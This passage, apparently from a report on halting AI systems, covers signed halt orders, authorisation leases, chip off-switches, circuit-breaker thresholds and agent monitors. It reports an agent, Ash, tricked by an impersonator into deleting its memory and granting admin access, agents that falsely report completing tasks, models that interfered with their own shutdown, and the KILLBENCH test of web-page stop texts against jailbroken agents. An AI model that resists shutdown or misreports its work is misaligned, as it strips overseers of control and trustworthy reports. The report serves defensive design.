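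This failed in the same channel, because every Discord account has a permanent user ID and Ash detected that the ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the copied name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

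Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by e-mail would need an equivalent there. The same weakness could also let a stranger restart an agent that its owner had halted.

Ash could not reliably halt itself either. In another test, a researcher pressed it for larger and larger concessions after it had published people's names without permission. Ash said "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but still replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to filter messages or stop its own processing. These are individual cases from an exploratory study, so they don't show how often agents fail this way. But one case is enough to show that a display name is not a sound basis for obeying a shutdown order.

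### A halt message from issue to confirmed effect

Suppose the duty manager at the benefits agency decides at 10:02 to stop the system from refusing claims but let it keep approving them. Her message names the system, the function to stop, the time and a sequence number, say 118. Her software signs the message with a private key that only she holds. The receiving program checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures, so someone who breaks into that program finds nothing there that would help them forge an order. If somebody changes "refusals" to "all payments" on the way, the check fails.

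A valid signature proves who sent the order but not that she was entitled to send it, so the receiving program looks her up in a list of permissions. She may suspend any function of the housing system but has no power over pensions, and the contractor's engineer may suspend the housing system for one hour at most. The law partly determines who belongs on the list. The agency must keep the list current, because the key of someone who left last year still produces valid signatures.

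An attacker who recorded a genuine message in March could send it again in June with its signature intact. This is called a replay attack, and it would be particularly dangerous with an order to resume. The receiving program prevents it by rejecting any sequence number that it has already accepted from that issuer. The time stamp protects against a different attack, in which the attacker intercepts a message and releases it hours later. The program has not yet accepted that sequence number, but the time stamp shows that the order is old. The program should refuse an old order to resume. It is harder to decide how to treat an old order to halt, but if a brief halt does little damage, the program should probably obey while asking the manager to confirm.

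The manager's software sends the message over two independent channels, such as the office network and a mobile connection. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Two cables that run through the same router don't give this protection. Both copies of the message carry the number 118, so the receiving program acts on the first to arrive and treats the second as a duplicate.

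Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, so enforcement must not depend on the model. Here, a gateway in front of the claims database receives the halt signal and withdraws permission to record refusals. The gateway is one of several places where the agency could have stopped the system.

The gateway then sends two acknowledgements. The first confirms that the order arrived. The second confirms that the halt has taken effect, gives the time of the last recorded refusal as 10:02:04, and states that 40 letters are still at the printers. The gateway signs both with its own key so that an attacker who has blocked the halt cannot forge them. A report from the agent itself is a poor substitute, because in several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. If no acknowledgement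 arrives within ten seconds, the manager's software alerts her and she phones the contractor.

Every message goes into a log, including those the gateway rejected, because a run of rejected orders may be the first sign of an attack. The log belongs on a separate machine. Ash could rewrite its own files, and the impostor got it to delete its records of past conversations, so a log stored among them could have disappeared too. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes how weak records let an attacker insert an instruction that nobody can trace or that seems to come from somebody else.

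None of this has to slow the halt, because a computer can check a signature in well under a second. The manager will lose more time if she has to fetch her key from a locked drawer at the office.

### Halting an agent through the content it reads

People who want to halt an agent may have no access to its program or credentials. The owner of a website under attack from someone else's agent, for example, can only change what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, by Lee, Kim and Park, presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can stop an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

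Lee and colleagues wrote 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. The requests used ten known styles of jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers placed a stop text in the second page each agent opened, so every agent that had not already refused the task received it. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents comply with a stop text once it reaches them. On a real website, some agents would never open the page containing the text.

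They compared four texts. The first was a handwritten command that imitated an instruction to the model, and the second was a legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws. The third was a string of characters that a computer had optimised to trigger refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The team also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents using one model, GPT-5.2. These agents completed 78.7% of the tasks when the pages contained no stop text.

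| Stop text | Malicious agents that halted on reading it, on average | Harmless tasks that agents still completed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages exclude agents that refused before they reached the text, and individual results varied widely. AutoGuard's best result was 98.1%, against agents that ran on Grok-4.3 and could process images. When the operator had instructed the agent beforehand to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4% and the handwritten command's to 7.7%. A malicious operator can add that instruction in a minute. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the small gap between the top two texts is weak evidence that one works better.

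A more serious problem is that the stop texts disrupt harmless tasks. On average, the handwritten command and the legal warning halted fewer than half of the malicious agents that read them, yet agents that encountered either text completed almost none of their harmless tasks. The texts also carry no proof of who wrote them, so anyone who can post a comment on a shopping site might be able to halt customers' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest using stop texts only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads, and eventually replacing them with an authenticated channel between websites and agents. Until such a channel exists, a stop text is a reasonable last resort for a website owner, but an organisation that runs its own agent has no reason to rely on one.

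### Pushed commands, polling and leases

A pushed command, such as the duty manager's message, goes out immediately, but anyone who blocks it keeps the system running. With polling, the program checks a server at regular intervals to see whether somebody has revoked its permission. This is easy to set up behind a firewall that refuses incoming connections, but the halt has to wait for the next check, and a program that gets no answer may keep running.

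An authorisation lease is permission to operate that lapses unless the program renews it. Blocking the renewal messages therefore stops the system once the lease expires. The temporary tokens that many online services accept are a simple form of lease, although a token that lasts an hour can delay the halt by up to an hour.

Suppose the gateway's lease lasts five minutes and the gateway renews it every minute. The system runs for almost five more minutes if the manager cancels further renewals just after one has gone through, and about four if she cancels just before the next. The same range applies when the renewal service fails. Someone planning a halt should therefore allow for five minutes, while someone planning for an outage can count on only about four. For a lease of length L that the gateway renews every R, the system stops between L − R and L after the authority refuses renewal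 or the service fails.

| Method | Time to halt when the connection works | What happens when the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed command | About a second | The system keeps running |
| Polling every minute | Up to a minute | The system keeps running, unless its designer treats silence as an order to stop |
| Five-minute lease, renewed every minute | Four to five minutes | The system stops after four to five minutes |

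An agency can combine a pushed command with a lease. The halt then normally takes a second, and an attacker who blocks the command can delay the halt by at most five minutes. At the average rate of 0.07 wrongful decisions a minute, a five-minute delay would lead to about a third of one wrongful decision at the benefits agency. Knight Capital would have lost $50 million in five minutes at its average rate of loss, so a trading router would need a lease of a few seconds and a renewal service that almost never failed.

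The gateway must also time the lease with its own clock, because an agent that controlled the clock could set it back and keep the lease from expiring.

### When to fail closed and when to fail open

A lease normally fails closed, but some functions of the same system may need to fail open. At the benefits agency, refusals should fail closed, because a claim that waits a day for a caseworker does less harm than a wrongful refusal. Monthly payments to existing tenants should fail open, continuing at the last confirmed amount.

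An agent that edits software or moves money should usually fail closed, since most of its work can wait. A system that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating should usually fail open and sound an alarm, unless the nurses can take over the monitoring at once.

If many systems that fail closed share a renewal service, an attacker can halt all of them by disabling that service. A function that fails open needs a second way to stop it that doesn't depend on the connection, such as a person on site who can disconnect the server.

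Longer leases help a system keep running through short outages. A renewal service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A five-minute lease keeps the system running if that downtime consists of separate two-minute interruptions, but if it all comes in a single night, the system stops for nearly the whole night. A one-day lease would cover that outage too, but a halt could then take a day whenever the pushed command failed to arrive.

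### How many people should have to sign

Requiring several signatures makes it harder for a thief or a rogue employee to issue a halt, but it also makes a genuine halt harder to issue. Suppose three people hold keys. Each has a 0.9 probability of being reachable in an emergency, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, all independently. If one signature is enough, the probability of reaching enough people is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and the probability that enough keys are stolen to issue a halt is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If two signatures are required, the first probability falls to 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%, and the second falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

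| Signatures required | Chance of reaching enough signers | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring a second signature cuts the risk of a forged halt about a hundredfold, but the chance that a genuine halt cannot be sent rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. Requiring the third as well removes a forgery risk that was already tiny and leaves the agency unable to issue a halt more than a quarter of the time. Requiring two of the three signatures is sensible where a false halt would do serious harm, and requiring one is better where it would do little.

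These figures assume that the three people's absences are unrelated to one another, and that thefts of their keys are too. Three managers at the same conference may all be out of reach, and a break-in at one office could expose every key. The table also leaves out the time spent finding the second signer. A ten-minute delay would have cost Knight about $100 million. One compromise is to let any one person halt the system for an hour and require a second signature to extend the halt.

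A lease reverses the effect, because the signatures keep the system running. If all three people had to sign each renewal, 27.1% of attempts would fail, and repeated failures would halt the system without anyone deciding to. A thief with enough keys could keep the system running against its owner's wishes. Renewals therefore usually have to be automatic, with people intervening only to refuse one.

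### Leases built into chips

A lease built into the chip would be much harder to remove than one that exists only in software. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) calls this an "operating license". A security module would block the chip from running unless it had an up-to-date key from the manufacturer or a regulator.

iPhones already have on-chip mechanisms that block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These commercial versions still need hardening, because manufacturers don't typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the chip. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates (firmware is the low-level software that runs a device). Later chips would show visible evidence of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit, and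 eventually chips would resist tampering altogether.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread the control over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and obtains permission as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority that issues licences, probably through the chip's owner.
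2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The nonce prevents replay because an old licence contains the wrong number. The block counts operations, so it doesn't need a clock that somebody could set back. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting the chip doesn't help an attacker. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

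Petrie chose a lease because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. But the licences would need to last for days, so that a network failure did not shut down legitimate users. If an agency made 100 wrongful decisions a day and its licence had three days left, withholding the next licence would still allow another 300. Withholding a licence would not have helped Knight, which lost its money in 45 minutes. Chip leases therefore suit stolen or smuggled chips, where a few days matter less, but they would make a poor emergency stop.

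*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder version from the RAND Corporation, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features in a similar way.

Ansari grades 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use. Chip off-switches are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A scheme in which several parties must approve a training run is rated "speculative", partly because nobody has settled what happens when one of them doesn't respond. By contrast, cloud providers already suspend customers' accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats a suspend command on the platform that runs a model as the software counterpart of a chip off-switch.

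CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure enough hardware. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. A programme that began today would therefore take roughly five and a half to eight years.

### The objections to chip off-switches

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects built-in kill switches outright. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

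Part of this argument concerns secret back doors, so it does not apply to a licence that every buyer knows about. The worry about a single point of failure is stronger. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker could unlock the chips by stealing the signing keys, or permanently disable them by destroying every copy of the keys. Petrie would require several signers, use different keys for different batches of chips and store encrypted backups in several places. These measures help, but each backup must also be guarded. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems.

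An authority with secure keys could still abuse its power. NVIDIA compares a chip off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states will not accept a control that gives another government leverage over them. Sharing the power among countries would help, but requiring unanimity would give each country a veto. One country could stop everybody's chips if all must approve each renewal, or protect a smuggler if all must agree to withhold one.

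The dispute also affects trade. PC Gamer reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing off-switches, but the summons suggests that the fear of losing foreign customers' trust is realistic. CNAS expects operating licences to help American firms, because the US could then replace broad export bans with narrower restrictions. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether foreign customers could otherwise buy the chips.

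### What chip makers have built so far

Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and US legislation has moved towards locating chips instead of disabling them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year to require a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement, but Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

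The authority behind a chip lease has to know where chips are so that it can tell which renewals to refuse. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

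The chip industry has publicly questioned whether such checks are practical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips.

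Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A year earlier, Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. It is unlikely to, because customers run the tool for their own benefit and a smuggler has no reason to share the results.

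## Setting triggers that halt a system automatically

Somebody has to decide what a circuit breaker measures and the threshold at which it halts the system. Programmers already have a standard design for one, but they created it for failures that are much easier to count than an AI system's mistakes.

### How a software circuit breaker works

When a program depends on another service over a network and that service fails, each new request may wait a long time for an answer that never comes. The waiting requests use up memory and connections until the first program fails too. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard with popularising a remedy. A breaker sits between the two programs and is always in one of three states, named after an electrical circuit:

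1. Closed: requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures. In the article's example, five failures trip the breaker, and any success resets the count to zero.
2. Open: the breaker rejects every request at once, without passing it on, until a waiting period ends.
3. Half-open: the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the waiting period restarts.

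Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a more cautious version. It counts failures within a set period, so that occasional ones don't add up, and closes only after several successful trials in a row. The waiting period can lengthen from seconds to minutes if the fault persists. An administrator can also open or close the breaker by hand.

At the benefits agency, such a breaker could protect the connection to the payroll database. After five failed lookups, the program would stop querying the database, queue claims, and try a single lookup after one minute.

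### When a wrong answer looks like a success

A lookup that never returns is clearly a failure, but an ordinary breaker would count a wrongful refusal as a success and reset the counter, because the refusal arrives promptly and in the right format, and the program records no error.

Agents can also falsely report that they have finished a task, as Shapira and colleagues saw. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, at least 616 ended with the agent telling the customer the task was done. Asking a second model to review the run helped little. Given one false success and one real one, the best of five reviewing models would rate the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers tended to treat a confident closing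 message as evidence of success. A simple statistical program trained on labelled examples reached 83% on new tasks, but a breaker can avoid guesswork if it can check the result directly, for example by looking for the refund in the database.

Even if a breaker can detect every error, it has to trip on the share of errors in a batch rather than on five errors in a row. If a system gets 6% of its decisions wrong, independently of one another, the chance that five particular decisions are all wrong is 0.06<sup>5</sup>, less than one in a million.

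Trial requests need the same adjustment. A system with a 6% error rate would get all ten trial decisions right 54% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that a system is healthy. Fifty successes in a row would be much better evidence, but a healthy system with a 2% error rate would get all fifty right only 36% of the time. The breaker should therefore tolerate an error or two in a longer trial, and a caseworker should check each trial decision before the letter goes out.

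### Which signals to measure, and how late they come

The table gives rough delays for a system like the agency's.

| Signal | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and action rates | Seconds | Wrong decisions made at normal speed |
| Tool errors | Seconds to minutes | Wrong actions that the tool accepts |
| Scores on fixed test cases | Minutes to a day | Faults that the test cases don't cover |
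| Shifts in outputs | Hours | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Human overrides | Hours to days | Errors that reviewers approve |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks to months | Errors that nobody contests |

The fastest signals mostly catch agents stuck in a loop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes limits on an agent's tool calls, the text it processes, its running time and the risk of a harmful change. An agent that reaches a limit must stop, hand over to a person or roll back. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies the same idea to groups of agents, with triggers such as a sudden rise in transactions between them. The responses it proposes range from slowing the busiest agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

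A trigger based on shifts in outputs would have caught the agency's payslip fault, which raised refusals from 15% of claims to 25%. A breaker set to trip at more than 100 refusals in 500 claims would have had more than a 99% chance of tripping within the first quarter of Monday's work. A healthy system would trip it about once in 1,000 batches of 500. A change in who applies could also trip it. A fault that caused equal numbers of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals would not, because the refusal rate would stay the same.

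Fixed test cases are old claims whose correct answers the agency already knows. It can run them every night and before installing a new version. They would have exposed the payslip fault only if they included a claim from somebody with two part-time jobs. They would also miss a change in employers' payroll format, because the stored claims keep the old format.

Ideally, the agency would track the rate of wrong decisions, but confirming that a decision was wrong takes time. A claimant has to receive the letter, suspect a mistake, gather payslips and appeal, and then someone has to decide the appeal. If only 2% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, even a 6% error rate takes more than eight days to produce 20 appeals, and the decisions on them come weeks later. The agency may never discover a wrongful approval, because the person who received the money has no reason to complain.

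A breaker that counts confirmed errors among last week's decisions will count almost none, even if the system made many errors, because nobody has decided the appeals yet.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the agency can identify errors quickly and its system normally gets 2% of decisions wrong. The breaker counts errors in batches of 500 decisions and halts the system when a batch reaches 20. A normal batch contains ten errors on average, but some contain more by chance. If the errors are independent, the probability of a false halt in one batch is

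P(X ≥ 20) = the sum, for k from 20 to 500, of C(500, k) × 0.02<sup>k</sup> × 0.98<sup>500−k</sup>

where X is the number of errors and C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 500. The result is 0.31%. If the error rate rises to 6%, a batch contains 30 errors on average, and the same formula with 0.06 and 0.94 gives a 98.1% chance of a halt in the first batch. At 2,000 decisions a day and 250 working days a year, the agency gets through 1,000 batches a year.

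| Errors that trigger a halt | Chance of a false halt per batch | False halts a year | Chance of catching a rise to 6% in the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.1% | 81 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.31% | 3 | 98.1% |
| 25 | 0.004% | One in about 27 years | 85.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 improves the chance of catching the rise by less than two percentage points and adds 78 false halts a year. If a real rise happens once a year, staff would face 81 false alarms for each true one and would probably start ignoring them.

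The lower threshold catches small rises more often. If the error rate goes from 2% to 3%, a threshold of 20 catches the rise in any one batch only 12% of the time, while a threshold of 15 catches it 54% of the time. Counting errors over a longer period works better. A second breaker that halted the system at 58 errors in a full day's 2,000 decisions would produce about one false halt a year and catch a rise to 3% on the first day about 62% of the time. The agency can run both breakers, using the short batch to catch large faults and the daily count to catch small ones.

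These figures depend on the errors being independent. If one employer sends a corrupted payroll file, ten errors may arrive together, and false halts will be more common than the formula predicts.

They also depend on somebody checking every decision. If a caseworker rechecks 40 a day, a batch of 500 takes 12.5 working days. At a 6% error rate, the caseworker would find the 20th error after about 333 checks on average, or just over eight days. By then the system would have made roughly 670 more wrong decisions than usual. But with so few batches a year, a threshold of 15 would cause fewer than two false halts annually, so an agency that checks a small sample can set a lower threshold.

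### Trading halts and price limits

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the US rules, which base halts on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
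| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Any time |

The rules were a pilot programme until the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent.

Individual stocks have price bands instead, which exchanges introduced after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Trades outside the band cannot go through, and if a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds during regular hours, its main exchange must pause trading. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands, though the exchanges were assessing their own scheme.

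The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands for overnight trading, due to start on 6 December 2026, that do not automatically pause trading when a stock reaches them. The bands generally extend 20% beyond the day's reference prices. The exchange can still order a halt, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band, and trading in the stock then stops until the overnight session ends. With few people trading at night, the bands block the most extreme trades and leave the harder decision of whether to halt to a person.

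Brokers must also check orders before they reach the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, under which the SEC acted against Knight Capital, requires controls that block orders exceeding a preset credit or capital threshold (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). Similarly, a spending limit in purchasing software would block an AI purchasing agent's oversized order before it reached a supplier.

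EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. Cancelling these orders does not reverse completed trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can halt one source of orders without halting the rest.

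It is harder to establish whether trading halts calm markets. A halt gives people time to check the news and raise money to buy, but traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. Trading would pause for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and close for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first to the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the scheme that night.

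US trading halted at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. The index closed down more than 7% on three of those days, but it never reached the next threshold, 13%, and there was no obvious rush toward it. The Chinese case looks like a magnet effect, partly because the two thresholds were so close together. Neither case proves much about cause, because nobody can observe the same day without the halt.

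The magnet effect depends on people knowing the threshold and having a reason to act before it is reached. That is unlikely with the agency's claims, but customers of an AI trading service might rush to withdraw their money if they knew the service was close to suspending withdrawals.

### Warnings before an agent does harm

A breaker that counts errors trips only after some have occurred, which is too late if one e-mail can leak a customer database. Several research groups are therefore trying to predict violations from an agent's earlier steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks three things after each step: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels: "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" or "violated".

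They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet several times on each of 40 simulated office and technical tasks, for a total of 357 recorded runs. They used 285 of these to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one risk level to another in a single step. Averaged over all tasks, an agent at mild risk had a 13% chance of violating on the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated risk and a 74% chance of staying at mild risk. An agent at elevated risk had a 7% chance of violating on the next step. A mild-risk agent therefore has a 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%, chance of violating within two steps. Within five steps, the chance is 46%.

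The averages combine tasks with very different rates. In communication tasks, mild risk led to a violation within five steps 85% of the time, but in system administration and debugging the figure was below 5% at every starting risk level. The monitor therefore uses separate estimates for each kind of task and intervenes when the predicted risk passes a threshold. On the other 72 runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation and 4 of the 34 safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and flagged 38% of safe runs.

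In this test, the kind of task almost determined whether a run had a violation. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent started would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor caught 95% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs. The test therefore gives little evidence that watching an agent's steps works better than knowing only what kind of task it has.

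The definition of a violation is also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their rules flag an e-mail sent after the agent read sensitive data but do not check whether the agent had first removed the private details. More than half of the runs ended in a violation, which would be very unusual for a deployed product. If only 1% of 10,000 runs did, a monitor with the same accuracy would catch about 95 of the 100 violations and raise nearly 1,200 false alarms.

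Other monitors also raise false alarms on harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29% of harmless runs. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor that stopped coding runs likely to fail cut the text the agent processed by 34%, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. That trade-off may be acceptable when a false alarm wastes only some computing time. The best figures come from a narrower field, autonomous driving, where *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system called ProbGuard gave almost 16 seconds' warning without false alarms.

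Whether stopping an agent helps depends on what happens after a restart as well as on the monitor's accuracy. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor that is right 90% of the time can either lower an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would succeed, and the monitor stops 45 of the bad runs and 5 of the good ones. If every restarted run fails, the agent loses five successes. If 80% of the 50 restarted runs succeed, it gains 40 and loses 5. Similarly, a correct halt at the benefits agency helps little if the claims then go to caseworkers who make the same mistake.

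### When to let the breaker decide

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests adjusting thresholds to how important the task is and whether its actions can be reversed. It also warns that a monitor built from another AI agent may be as unreliable as the agent it watches. A trading router like Knight Capital's needs a circuit breaker even if it sometimes trips needlessly. The benefits agency has more time to investigate before halting its system. If it decides 250 claims an hour and the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, an hour of investigation allows ten extra wrong decisions, while a mistaken full halt of an hour delays 250 claims.

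The agency can largely avoid both problems by having the breaker hold refusal letters automatically while a manager decides within the hour whether to halt the system. A false alarm then delays about 38 letters by an hour. The letters should stay on hold if the manager doesn't respond.

An automatic trigger also gives outsiders a way to stop the system. If someone added 40 hopeless claims to 460 genuine ones, refusals would usually pass 100 in 500 and trip the agency's breaker. If the breaker counted unverified complaints instead, a few dozen e-mails might be enough. The agency can make this harder by counting only claims from people whose identity it has confirmed, and by requiring a second signal that outsiders cannot easily influence, such as a caseworker's rechecks. Waiting for the second signal slows the halt, so this requirement suits a full shutdown better than a temporary hold on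 letters.

Somebody who wants the system to keep running can instead try to stay below the threshold. A fraud ring that obtained five wrongful approvals in every 500 decisions would raise the error rate only from 2% to 3%, which the 20-error breaker would miss in most batches. The daily count would probably catch the fraud within two days if the rechecks include approvals as well as refusals.

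## Stopping in a safe state and deciding when to restart

A system that halts on time can still cause an accident if it stops in the wrong way. In October 2021 a self-driving test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the driving software mistook a trivial rounding discrepancy for a sign that it had lost the car's position, and switched itself off. The software stopped driving before anything else had taken over, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

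### Cutting the power or braking first

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 gives engineers three categories of stop to choose from when they design machinery. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for industrial robots. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for an AI agent that transfers money.

| Category | What the machine does | Rough equivalent for an agent |
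|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Someone kills the program in the middle of a transfer |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then loses power once it is still | The program completes or reverses the current transfer, then loses its credentials |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | The program pauses and keeps its credentials |

A category 0 stop can be hazardous, although it sounds the safest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that a robot can leave its programmed path as each joint brakes as fast as it can. Other machines coast, and Schneider Electric tells people to stay clear until the machines have stopped. In a category 1 stop, the robot stays on its path, and the delay before the power is cut can be short, about one second for the robot controller in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 when there is danger, presumably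 because a machine that still has power can move again.

Killing the agent in the middle of a transfer might take money out of one account without paying it into the other, so a category 1 stop is usually better. But if an intruder is using the agent to empty accounts, each extra second does more damage than a half-finished transfer, so the operator should cut the agent off immediately and repair the records afterwards. A simple pause is suitable for maintenance.

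Some systems cannot stop quickly. A chemical reactor holds material under heat and pressure, and closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release the operator wanted to prevent. Perez describes how plants instead shut down in a fixed order. Trained operators respond to the first alarm, automatic valves bring the process to a predefined safe state, and relief valves and physical containment serve as backups. Under US law, even a court that halts dangerous work in an emergency cannot exclude the people needed to close it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

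The equipment that carries out the shutdown sequence also needs protection. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. For the same reason, an AI agent should have no access to the program that shuts it down.

A gradual stop can also frighten the people affected. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where everyone can get off safely. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage on the London Underground pulled the alarm and saw little sign that anyone had noticed. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Whoever halts an AI system gradually should tell its users straight away that the halt has begun, because users may otherwise take risks to get around the fault.

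### Lac-Mégantic: a train that stopped but did not stay stopped

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) describes that night in detail.

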